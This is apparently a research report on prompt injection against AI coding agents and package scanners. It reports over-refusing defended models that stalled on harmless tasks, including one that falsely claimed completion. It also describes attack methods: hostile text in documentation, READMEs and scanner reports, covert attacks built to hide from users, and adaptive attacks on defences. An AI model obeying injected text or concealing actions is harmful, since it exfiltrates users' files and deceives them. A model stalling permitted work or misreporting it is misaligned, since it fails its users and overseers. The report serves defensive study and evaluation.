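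No hostile code ran, because the packages didn't exist. The guides came from a local copy of the tool, and Shmueli put nothing false into the public collection. A real attacker would have to register the package and get the document past the maintainers.

It is uncertain how hard that would be. Shmueli found no automatic check of the content at any stage, and saw maintainers accept documents within hours while proposals to fix security problems waited without a review. One detailed vulnerability report, from March 12, had an assigned maintainer but no public reply. Because of this, Shmueli published the new findings without sending them to the maintainers, who had no chance to respond first. Shmueli also develops a rival tool that takes no documents from volunteers. The counts come from a simple search for a fixed name, which leaves little room for bias, but Shmueli chose the target and the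 prompts.

A similar service reacted faster. In February 2026, Noma Security reported that Context7, which also supplies documentation to agents, passed on outsiders' custom rules without filtering them. Upstash, the company behind Context7, published a fix on February 23.

### How far these cases bear on package scanners

None of these cases involved a package scanner whose output hijacked the agent that queried it. The closest parallel comes from later work by Tenet on Seer, Sentry's AI agent for diagnosing errors and suggesting fixes. In the attack SecurityWeek describes, Seer reads a false error report containing a proposed fix, adopts the fix as its own, and passes it to a coding agent, which trusts Seer and runs the attacker's code.

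An AI package scanner can be in much the same position as Seer. It reads material from strangers, forms a judgement and reports to an agent that has been told to rely on it. The Hades malware contained a comment addressed to the scanner's model, meant to influence how the model read it. The Seer case shows that a planted instruction can still be present after the tool has formed its judgement.

Whether a scanner would pass on an instruction like this depends mostly on whether it can return written text, such as a summary, or only scores, which have no room for a command. Seer is designed to propose repairs, so its answers have to be detailed enough for another agent to carry out. The instruction field in SafeDep's answers resembles the official advice that Tenet's false reports imitated, but outsiders can write in Sentry's reports without anyone's permission and may not have such access to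 SafeDep's field.

Anyone can publish a package, so putting hostile text where a scanner will read it is about as easy as sending Sentry a false report. Context Hub, by contrast, has maintainers who could reject a document.

The agent's task may matter too. Tenet's victims were fixing errors, and the agents in Shmueli's test were following a guide, so both tasks involved looking for instructions on what to do next. An agent that queries a scanner is checking whether something is safe. It may be more alert then, as Nutrient's agent was when the engineer asked about one suspicious command. Counting on this would be unwise, because many agents query a scanner only as a routine step before an installation.

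Some agents do the scanner's work themselves by reading a package's files or searching a project for flaws. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, built an exploit against Claude Code and Codex that works while they are looking for vulnerabilities. The institute used recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An agent doing this work usually also has shell access, whereas a scanner company can run its model on a separate machine with no tools and nothing worth stealing.

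## How often attacks succeed in tests

To test indirect prompt injection, researchers give an agent an ordinary task and plant an attacker's instruction in material the agent will read while doing it. For the date-library example, a researcher would need a small web application, a request to add the library, and a scanner whose report contains the planted instruction, such as one to create a file outside the project. After the run, one program would check whether the application has a working date library, and another would check whether the file exists.

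The checks are separate because all four combinations can happen. The agent may add the library and ignore the instruction, as the developer would want. It may create the file and forget the library, do both, or do neither. Over many runs, the checks give two measures:

attack success rate = runs that achieved the attacker's goal ÷ runs with a planted instruction

task completion = runs that completed the user's task ÷ all runs

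An attack success rate is hard to interpret without a measure of task completion, which researchers often call "utility". An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0% but be useless. A weak model can also have a low rate because it can't do what the attacker wants, such as finding a file and uploading it in the right format.

### AgentDojo

Two of this year's studies use AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel-booking service and the messaging program Slack. Hofer and colleagues, whose team includes Debenedetti, explain that it places the attacker's text where a stranger's words would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Ordinary software, rather than a language model, then checks the simulated world to see whether, for example, a payment went out. AgentDojo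 also gives the agent each attacker's task as a legitimate request, to test whether the agent can do it at all.

The version of AgentDojo in *Will the User Ever Know?* has 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task. The workspace setting accounts for 560 of them, or 59%, so an overall score mostly reflects tasks involving email, calendars and files. None of the four settings involves installing software.

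AgentDojo's simulated environment remains more useful than its original attacks, which are fixed texts. A newer model may resist a familiar text and still fail against a new one. The 2026 studies therefore either keep the environment and change the attacks or the measures, or build new tests around software projects.

### Attacks that a program improves

In a June 2026 assessment, Hofer and colleagues used software to search for better attacks. They used 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo's four settings and attacked two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

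They compared two search methods developed for jailbreaking. The first, GCG, surrounds the attacker's request with strings of word fragments and swaps fragments to make the model more likely to say that it will comply. It chooses the swaps using the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output, so it works directly only on models whose weights are available. The second, TAP, requires only querying the agent. One language model writes several candidate messages, another scores each from 1 to 10 on how far the agent went along with it, and the first uses the scores to write the next round.

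TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B and GCG in 24.1%. The team attributes the gap to GCG's instability when run with a reasonable amount of computing power, so an attacker with more might succeed more often with it. TAP succeeded in only about 5% of attempts against GPT-5. Attacks that the team had tuned on the small open models didn't carry over to GPT-5. This suggests that an attacker needs access to the target model, or one much like it, to prepare properly, though a subscription usually gives enough access to a commercial coding agent.

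The team also optimised a single text over many user tasks, and it did as well as or better than texts made for one task. An attacker who writes a package's documentation also has to write for many possible tasks, since they don't know what a developer's agent will be working on when it reads the text.

### Attacks that leave no trace in the reply

A standard attack success rate doesn't show whether the user could have noticed. *Will the User Ever Know?*, from August 2026, splits it into two parts:

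attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

A successful attack is overt if the agent's final reply reveals the unwanted action and covert if it doesn't. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the replies and compared its classifications with those of a second model and of people.

The researchers first looked at 2,087 successful runs of earlier attacks. In 71% of the overt cases, the agent wrote its reply right after the attacker's task, while in 68% of the covert cases it went back to the user's task first. They attribute this to the final reply mostly describing whatever the agent did last. They then designed an attack that steers the agent back to the user's task, and tested it on all 949 AgentDojo pairs with four models, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its covert success rate was 3.79 to 12.01 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier attack's,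 depending on the model.

This makes high task completion under attack ambiguous. The agent may have ignored the hostile text, or it may have obeyed and then finished the job so well that nobody had a reason to check. In the date-library example, an agent that obeys still delivers a working library and a cheerful message.

The study counts only the final reply, though. A coding agent often displays its commands as it works, and the developer can review the files it changes. A developer who checked these could see some of the covert successes, but many developers let agents work unattended because they don't want to do that checking.

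### Instructions in project files

In *You Told Me to Do It* (March 2026), Kao, Li and colleagues tested a situation much closer to package installation. They collected 500 real README files, which explain how to install and use a project, and added instructions to send a private file from the user's computer to an attacker. They argue that AgentDojo's personal-assistant tasks miss this situation, in which the agent reads a document in order to follow it.

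The team varied the attacks in three ways. The wording could be a direct command, a helpful suggestion, a request from a colleague or a company policy. The instruction could be in the README itself or in a document up to five links away. And it could be an exact shell command or a more general request, such as emailing the file to someone. On one commercially deployed agent, the private file left the computer in up to 85% of runs. Results were similar across five programming languages and three positions in the file. (Tenet's figure for false Sentry reports is also 85%, but the two tests have nothing else in common.)

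"Up to 85%" refers to the result under the most favourable conditions, so the average was probably lower. In a simulation, models from four families also generally followed the instructions. The 85% is better evidence than the simulation because it comes from tests on a complete product, in which the files were actually sent.

Kao and colleagues also ran a study with 15 people, none of whom detected the planted instructions. With so few participants, the true detection rate could be well above zero. If 18% of people would notice, the chance that 15 people would all miss it is

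(1 − 0.18)¹⁵ ≈ 0.05

so the result rules out a high detection rate but not a modest one. Even 18% would be poor protection if a person's review were the only check.

As in Shmueli's test with Context Hub, the agents had a guide to follow, so the results may not apply when the same text appears in a scanner's report.

*Trojan Horse* (October 2026) puts the hostile text in a whole project. Each entry in its benchmark, TrojanBench, is a working copy of a real open-source project, with its tests, settings and documentation, in which an automated tool has hidden a payload. The agent gets a task based on the project's history, such as repairing a bug, adding a feature, or changing the dependencies or build system. The task never mentions the payload.

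This reflects daily work better than a test in which the user tells the agent to follow a particular document, because the agent has to come across the text on its own. But the results then also depend on which files the agent reads. An agent that reads only two files may miss the payload entirely, and the results don't distinguish that run from one where the agent read the text and resisted it. *Trojan Horse* records each payload's location, file type and disguise, so researchers can at least compare results by location and disguise.

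### A public competition with government testers

The security company Gray Swan held a public competition to find attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Their co-authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test AI models. Others work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the paper isn't independent of companies that make AI models.

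According to Gray Swan, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts over three weeks against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered coding agents, agents that operate a computer through its screen, and assistants that use tools to handle email or shopping. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2% of attempts.

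That percentage isn't the attack success rate for any particular model, because participants chose their own targets, many of their attempts were presumably early drafts, and they could reuse attacks that worked. The requirement to conceal the attack also lowers the figure, since an action didn't count if the agent disclosed it. The more useful result is that hundreds of people competing for a share of $40,000 found thousands of attacks that worked on leading models.

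### What developers report about their own models

Gray Swan, again working with the two government bodies and several AI companies, turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. It chose attacks that had worked on several models, and their goals include stealing data, destroying it and spending the user's money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 1 report on the model's abilities and risks, includes results for 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios.

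Against Fable 5.1, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic decided which results to publish. Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked in recent competitions, because attacks tailored to a model do better against it.

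These are fixed attacks, and Anthropic warns that a fixed set can give a false sense of security. The card therefore includes a test with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against the newer ones, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. The table gives the results for models that used extended thinking (written reasoning before they act) but not the detectors Anthropic adds in its products.

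| Model | Earlier attacker: successful attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios broken at least once | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

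Both halves of the table cover the same models and scenarios, and only the attacker's training differs. Opus 5 went from the second-lowest attack success rate to the highest when the attacker was better trained. A low rate against one attacker is therefore weak evidence of a low rate against another.

Most of the attacks on Fable 5.1 didn't reach it, because a classifier in its public version passes requests that look like risky cybersecurity work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the first test, which used the earlier attacker, and about 64% in the second, which used the stronger one. All the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered in the first test or the 2,826 it answered in the second.

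The zeros are encouraging about Fable 5.1, but less so than they look, because the classifier didn't hand over requests at random. It may have removed the attacks most likely to work, leaving Fable 5.1 with ones that were easier to resist. For a developer, the combined rate is the one that applies, because an agent set to use Fable 5.1 will sometimes run on Opus 4.8.

In the card, Anthropic calls the stronger attacker's conditions "highly permissive" because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact situation they will face, and each failed attempt makes them easier to detect. This objection is fair for a company's private email agent but weaker for packages. An attacker can install the same coding agent, connect it to the same public scanner and practise privately, much as Pezo suggested attackers could do with documentation.

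The September figures are one model behind, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Its card again covers prompt injection, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison can't be converted into a rate. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attacks came directly in a chat and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content, as they would in a scanner's report.

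### Repeated attempts

An attacker rarely has to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a success rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. An attacker would pass the halfway mark after 69 attempts.

Attempts often aren't independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a computer's screen without safeguards. If attempts were independent, ten would have an 86% chance of at least one success, and 200 would be practically certain to succeed. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%. The earlier Shade attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. At that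 rate, 200 independent attempts at each of the 40 scenarios should break almost all of them, but Shade broke 27.

This is probably because an average rate mixes easy scenarios with hard ones. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario and never in another. The average is 25%, but no number of attempts will succeed in the second scenario. Repetition helps an attacker most when the agent's answers vary from run to run, and least when the agent consistently recognises the trick. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed.

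Studies also count repeated attempts differently. Hofer and colleagues report a success rate of about 5% against GPT-5, and a 30% rate of at least one success in four independent attempts. Four attempts at 5% each could succeed on at most 20% of cases, even if every success fell on a different case. The two figures therefore can't be averages over the same set of attempts, and neither can be used to calculate the other.

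For packages, repetition usually means many victims and not many attempts on one. If 10,000 agents read the same hostile text and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

successes. This expected number doesn't depend on independence. What does depend on it is how the successes fall. If the agents all run the same model on similar tasks, they may nearly all resist the text or fail in large numbers together. A rate that sounds negligible to one developer can thus be worth the trouble for an attacker with a popular package, who doesn't need to choose the victims.

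### Why the figures don't form a ranking

The success rates of 1.0%, 5%, 57% and 85% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that some agents are dozens of times safer than others. The 1.0% is the chance of success within fifteen attempts using known attacks, while the 57% is the average over single attempts by a program that had trained on the test scenarios. The 85% is the highest success rate in a study of agents that were following installation instructions.

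The same model can get different results on nominally the same benchmark. The Decoder, reporting on the launch of Opus 5, gives the model's attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% after fifteen attempts. In September, Anthropic gave it as 4.8%. By then, the company had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and begun to include answers from fallback models, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 5 became easier to attack.

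Success rates also depend on the tools an agent uses, but results differ on which tools are riskiest. Fixed attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often when the agent worked through a computer's screen, at 4.1% after fifteen attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding. With Shade the order reversed. Attacks in coding succeeded in 9.26% or 56.87% of attempts, depending on the attacker, while those on screen use succeeded in 0.07%, or two of 2,800. In the February figures that VentureBeat quotes, none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment succeeded. The attackers in the later tests were probably better, since Claude models are unlikely to have become so much worse at resisting attacks in coding during 2026.

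An agent's permissions limit the harm a successful attack can do. The worst result in AgentDojo is a false transfer in a simulated bank, while in the README study it is a private file being sent to a stranger. An agent without network access couldn't have sent the file, so the attack success rate on that test would have been 0% even if its model had tried to follow the injected instructions.

Simple mistakes can also affect the numbers. Gray Swan found that in some of its earlier tests for Anthropic, runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed. Anthropic corrected the figures in the September card, so differences between those figures and the ones in older cards partly reflect different settings.

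Comparisons are most reliable within a single test. TAP beat GCG on the same model and tasks. Against the stronger version of Shade, Sonnet 5 resisted far more often than Opus 5 in the same scenarios and with the same number of attempts. These results don't establish how either model would do against an attacker who targets package scanners.

None of these tests appears to have given an agent a package scanner's report. TrojanBench comes close with its dependency tasks, but its hostile text is in the project's own files. The README study tests documents that a scanner might quote, but it doesn't include a scanner. A suitable test would need several kinds of report, from bare scores to long quotations from a package's documentation. It would also need to check whether the agent ran a forbidden command, which packages it installed, and whether it passed on the scanner's warning.

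Attacks on agents that query package scanners could succeed more or less often than the existing figures suggest. They should rarely work when the scanner returns only a score. But when a report includes text written by the package's author, that text may only have to get the agent to install a package, which it was about to do anyway. That request is less suspicious than one for a private file.

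## Defences that train the model or screen the text

Developers and AI companies can try to stop hostile text from redirecting an agent by training the model to resist such text, removing the text before the model reads it, or letting the model read everything and then checking each action it proposes. In the date-library example, they would change the model, the scanner's report, or what happens to the install command the model writes.

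Any of these defences can also stop the agent from doing its job, so the share of ordinary tasks it still completes matters as much as the attack success rate.

### Training the model to resist

Training against injection usually starts with examples in which hostile text interrupts a task. SecAlign++, one of the main methods, pairs each example with two answers, one that continues the user's task and one that obeys the attacker. It then trains the model to prefer the first.

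Training a model to resist prompt injection can also make it distrust useful tool outputs. Dhouib and colleagues found that a defended model wouldn't look up a verification code. They give seven examples of harmless tasks on Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google. In one, the user asked the agent to open a course for enrolment, and the tool responded that the agent had to publish the syllabus first. The SecAlign++ version of the model stopped to ask whether it should. The original model completed all seven tasks, while the SecAlign++ version left four unfinished. A version that the team had trained only to imitate sample answers finished none of them, and sometimes claimed that it had. The team picked these tasks to illustrate the problem and wrote three of them itself, so they don't show how often it occurs.

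A coding agent with this habit might read the scanner's advice to use a newer version of the date library and relay it to the developer without making the change. That would suit a developer who wants to approve every change, but one who had left the agent to work alone would come back to an unfinished job.

Dhouib and colleagues designed their own method, RAISED, to avoid this. It uses two copies of the model: a teacher that stays unchanged and a student that learns. The teacher first invents practice tasks, each with a few working tools, a user's request, and a program that checks whether the agent completed the task. In many of them, the agent can succeed only by following guidance in a tool output, such as an error message that names the correct record. Some of this guidance resembles an injection by design, so the student can't learn to reject text by its tone alone. The teacher then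 attempts the tasks, and the team keeps 10,000 successful runs. Finally, the teacher writes hostile instructions and inserts them into the tool outputs, without seeing the user's request.

The student reads these runs, about half of them with the hostile text included. At each point where the teacher wrote something, the student predicts the next word fragment. Its target is always the teacher's prediction from the clean version of the run. If *q*(*v*) is the probability that the teacher gives to fragment *v*, and *p*(*v*) is the student's, training reduces the quantity

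D(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*v*) · ln(*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*))

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose the teacher, after reading a clean scanner report, gives 90% to "install" and 10% to "ask", while the student has read a report with an injection and gives each 50%. Then

D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

and training moves the student back towards 90% and 10%. The student thus learns to behave as if the injection weren't there, while the legitimate guidance in the same output still counts. The result is a model with slightly different weights that needs no extra steps when an agent uses it.

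The table shows results for Gemma 4 12B on AgentDojo. PromptGuard 2 is a detector that screens tool outputs without changing the model.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |

SecAlign++ and RAISED resist these attacks about equally well, but RAISED lowers the task completion rate by one percentage point and SecAlign++ lowers it by seven. The gap was wider on AgentDyn, a newer test in which outside text can include instructions the agent needs. Without an attack, the original model completed 61.7% of those tasks, the RAISED version 60.0% and the SecAlign++ version 45.6%. The choice of practice tasks seems to matter, since RAISED's completion rate on AgentDojo fell to 80.8%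 when the team stopped steering the teacher towards tasks that depend on a tool's guidance.

Longer training can lower the attack success rate but also harm a model's coding ability, which security tests don't measure. On Nemotron 3 Nano, another open model, doubling the length of SecAlign++ training cut attack success on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%. But the model's score on one test of short Python problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%, while its score on a second Python test hardly changed.

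In RAISED, the student copies the teacher's mistakes, so if the original model would have chosen a poor date library after reading a clean report, the defended model will too. Dhouib and colleagues tested only three open models, none larger than 30 billion parameters, and used only fixed attacks.

### Screening the tool output

The simplest screen is a detector, which reads each tool output before the agent does, estimates whether it contains an injection, and passes it on or blocks it. Meta's PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier of this kind, with 86 million parameters. In Dhouib and colleagues' test, it replaced any suspicious output with a short notice, which removed the injection along with everything the agent needed from that output. It therefore lowered both attack success in the table and the number of tasks completed under attack.

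Other detectors interfere with ordinary work too. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences. Even when there was no attack, two of the detectors, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the share of tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model. If a detector discards a scanner's report, the agent has no verdict on the package.

Tool result parsing keeps the useful part of an output instead of accepting or rejecting the whole. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* describes two modules. Before the agent calls a tool, the first module, ParseData, asks a language model what data it expects, what format the data should have, and what limits the values should fall within. The model answers before it sees the output, so hostile text in the output can't influence its answers. When the output arrives, the model extracts only the data that fits those answers,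 and the agent reads the extract instead of the original.

For the date library, the model might expect a maintenance score between 0 and 1 and a version number made of digits and full stops. If the report contained a score of 0.80, a sentence recommending version 4.2.1 and a paragraph of the library's documentation, ParseData would keep only "0.80" and "4.2.1". The agent would not see the paragraph or any instruction in it.

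The extraction is less strict than a format check in ordinary software because a language model does it and has to read the hostile text. A value can also fit the format and be false. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* gives the example of a payment to a doctor, where an attacker supplies their own email address as the doctor's. The agent then calls the right tool with the wrong argument, and the defence doesn't detect the error. The paper leaves this problem to later work, and *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) proposes a defence. The gap is serious for a package scanner because a false verdict or a bad version number has the same form as a correct one.

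Parsing is harder when the user needs the full text. If a developer asks why the scanner rejected a package, a value such as "0.12" doesn't explain the decision. The second module, CheckTool, handles explanations and other long text. It gives the text to a language model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If the model makes no call, CheckTool passes the text to the agent unchanged. Otherwise, it either rejects the text or asks the language model to delete whatever prompted the call.

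CheckTool works for an email that the user only wants summarised, because summarising it should not require another tool. But the most useful sentence in a scanner's report may be a recommendation to install a fixed version. That sentence could easily prompt a tool call, and CheckTool might then delete the advice the developer connected the scanner to get.

The two modules together stopped nearly all the attacks in the paper's tests on AgentDojo. With Qwen3-32B, the strongest of three fixed attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time without a defence and 0.1% with ParseData followed by CheckTool. But the defence also reduced the share of tasks completed from 83.5% to 45.4%, even when there was no attack. With the other two models, the number of completed tasks fell by about a fifth and two fifths.

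Much of the drop in completed tasks on Qwen3-32B came from CheckTool, which often wrongly deleted ordinary data. The model completed 63.9% of tasks with ParseData alone and 42.3% with CheckTool alone. But on gpt-oss-120b, the strongest attack succeeded 4.5% of the time against ParseData alone, compared with 0.5% against both modules together. ParseData alone looks like the better choice for a scanner that returns mainly scores and version numbers. The scanner company could do ParseData's job more cheaply and reliably by returning those values in separate fields.

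### Checking what caused an action

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read the full tool output, then tests why the agent proposed a tool call. If the user's request is the main reason, the model should propose much the same call when given a version of the tool output with its persuasive force removed. If hostile text is the reason, the call should change or disappear. AttriGuard takes the conversation so far and a proposed call as input, and either runs or blocks the call.

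Suppose the scanner's report on the date library contains hostile text about sending a private file to an outside address. The comparison then goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the report and proposes a call that would send the file. AttriGuard holds the call.
2. A separate language model rewrites the report. It turns structured data into plain sentences, and commands into statements about what the text recommends. The strictest setting also weakens claims that a step is necessary.
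3. AttriGuard gives the agent's model the same request and the same record of earlier actions, but with the rewritten report in place of the original. The model proposes its next call again.
4. AttriGuard compares the two proposals. If the second run doesn't call the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If the tool and its arguments match, AttriGuard runs it. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's request.
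5. After a block, the agent receives an empty result with a warning and continues with the task.

Here the second run would probably propose installing the library, so AttriGuard would block the call that sends the file. If the first run had also proposed installing the library, the two runs would agree and AttriGuard would allow it. Both runs must have the same earlier actions because they could otherwise differ for harmless reasons, such as doing two steps in a different order.

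The comparison is a rough substitute for a quantity that He and colleagues call the control effect. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the model proposes call *c* after reading the original output, and *p*₀(*c*) the probability after reading a version that informs the model but can't steer it. The control effect is

CE(*c*) = ln *p*(*c*) − ln *p*₀(*c*)

If the model would propose the installation 80% of the time with the original report and 78% with the harmless version, the effect is about 0.03. If it would send the file 60% of the time with the original and 1% with the harmless version, the effect is about 4.1. Companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal its probabilities, so AttriGuard does one extra run instead of calculating these numbers.

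When He and colleagues gave a GPT-4.1 mini agent only the rewritten report, it completed 61.8% of tasks with no attack present, compared with 70.6% under the normal procedure. The agent did worse because rewriting can lose details that the task needs.

None of four fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard. The share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama 3.3 70B and rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The time per task roughly tripled, from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini. On travel-booking tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, Llama's completion rate dropped by about 20%. Long tasks give AttriGuard more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate calls, for example, the chance of at least one wrong block in 18 calls would be

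1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.30

and a coding agent may make hundreds of calls for one request. He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it outright.

AttriGuard's test also excluded some cases, including those where the user lets outside text decide what the agent does, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list that an attacker can edit. A request to follow a package's setup guide is similar. The agents in Shmueli's test with Context Hub and in the README study had instructions of that kind, so AttriGuard's results may not apply to them.

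A more basic objection is that a tool output can cause an action that the user has fully authorised. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without supplying the account number. The agent has to get the number from a tool, so the tool's output influences the transfer, but the user still chose Alice. Similarly, a developer who asks for a safe version of a date library expects the scanner's answer to determine the version.

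Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases, each pairing an authorised action with a matching unauthorised one, such as a transfer to Alice and a transfer to someone else. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In a live test on 14 tasks, however, it reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9% when outside text conflicted with the user's request. The live test is closer to normal use because the agent chose its own actions. The 24 cases are a narrower test, and they suggest that AttriGuard has trouble when the tool is right and only an argument is wrong. Later work has started to treat that problem separately. For example, *ActGuard* (2026) has one check for unexpected tools and another for contaminated arguments in calls to expected ones.

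### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the figures for these defences come from tests with fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks that were adapted to each defence and used considerable computing power. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the 12 were defences against jailbreaking, but those against prompt injection did no better as a group.

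Meta SecAlign, a model trained with SecAlign++, had an attack success rate of 2% against AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% against the attacks by Nasr and colleagues. RAISED's rate of 1.0% also comes from fixed attacks, so RAISED may do no better against attacks like theirs.

Human attackers in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the team's automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

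Other teams have since attacked some of the same defences with their own methods. One of these defences, MELON, reruns the agent without the user's request and treats a tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection.

| Defence | Kind | Nasr and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% | 5% and 28% | 52% and 56% |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs | 76% to 95% | Not tested | 82% |
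| Meta SecAlign | Trained model | 96% | Not tested | 25% |
| AttriGuard | Comparison of two runs | Not tested | Not tested | 7% and 10% |

Where a cell has two figures, they are for different models, except with MELON, where the higher figure is for an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked.

PIGuard's measured effectiveness depends heavily on the attacker. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 4.6% against PIGuard, while He and colleagues measured 52%. Ma and colleagues' attacker had six rounds to improve one text and didn't know what the user would ask for. He and colleagues' attacker knew the user's request and the defence, and had up to 200 attempts at each case, of which only one had to succeed. Both tests were adaptive, so calling a test adaptive gives little indication of how strong the attack was. A malicious package's author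 falls between these two attackers, because they don't know the developer's task but have far more than six rounds to practise.

Ma and colleagues' attacks on GPT-4o mini with PIGuard also succeeded more often when the user left the choice of action to outside text (54.2%) than when the user specified the whole action (17.3%). When the user asks the agent to do whatever a document recommends, an injection can look like ordinary content, so a filter that looks for commands may miss it. A developer who asks for a particular library is therefore less exposed than one who asks the agent to carry out every recommendation in a scanner's report.

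Several defences from 2026 have faced adaptive tests, though mostly by their own designers. AttriGuard did well in He and colleagues' test, where the attacker succeeded in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini and 6 of 61 on Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts per case on Gemini produced no further successes. The test used AttriGuard's strictest setting, under which agents complete slightly fewer tasks than under the setting used for its main results. All the successful attacks aimed to get the agent to visit a web page, which could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task. This is discouraging for package security, because installing one more package often looks like a reasonable step too.

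*CounterSteer* (2026), which adjusts the model's internal state as it runs, cut the success of an attack like Ma and colleagues' to about a quarter of its undefended level on two models. It was weakest against attacks that changed only the arguments of a call. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes the hostile passage and keeps the text around it, and tests it against an attacker who knows the filter's full design. Two other defences in that test kept attack success low only by discarding the text that contained the answer, and their accuracy on one set of questions fell to 6.2% and 9.8%. ROPE, a 2026 design that restricts the agent's actions instead of screening text, was one of the ten defences Ma and colleagues tested, and it resisted the attack better than the detectors did.

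Tool result parsing has results only against fixed attacks. Dhouib and colleagues did try to test RAISED with an attack program from *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026). The program learns from its successful attacks, but in most set-ups it had none to learn from. Dhouib and colleagues sensibly don't count this as evidence that RAISED is robust, since a different attacker might have succeeded. Yin and colleagues tested eight other defences and found none that stayed highly useful and also resisted adaptive attacks.

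Two newer training methods, *CoER* (2026) and *CoDeL* (2026), develop a defence alongside an attacker that adapts to it. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, models gained meaningful resistance only when trained against attacks optimised during training. That resistance covered only the kinds of attack used in training, and text gives an attacker far more freedom than small changes to an image do.

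### Combining imperfect defences

Defenders can reply that a defence can be worth having even if attackers can break it. Nasr and colleagues tested whether attackers could break a defence, not how much effort it would take, and they gave their attackers more resources than most criminals would spend on one target. They still call detectors a "useful—but limited" component that can stop unsophisticated attacks. Dhouib and colleagues present RAISED as an addition to access controls and isolation, not a replacement for them, and He and colleagues note that developers can combine AttriGuard with a trained model.

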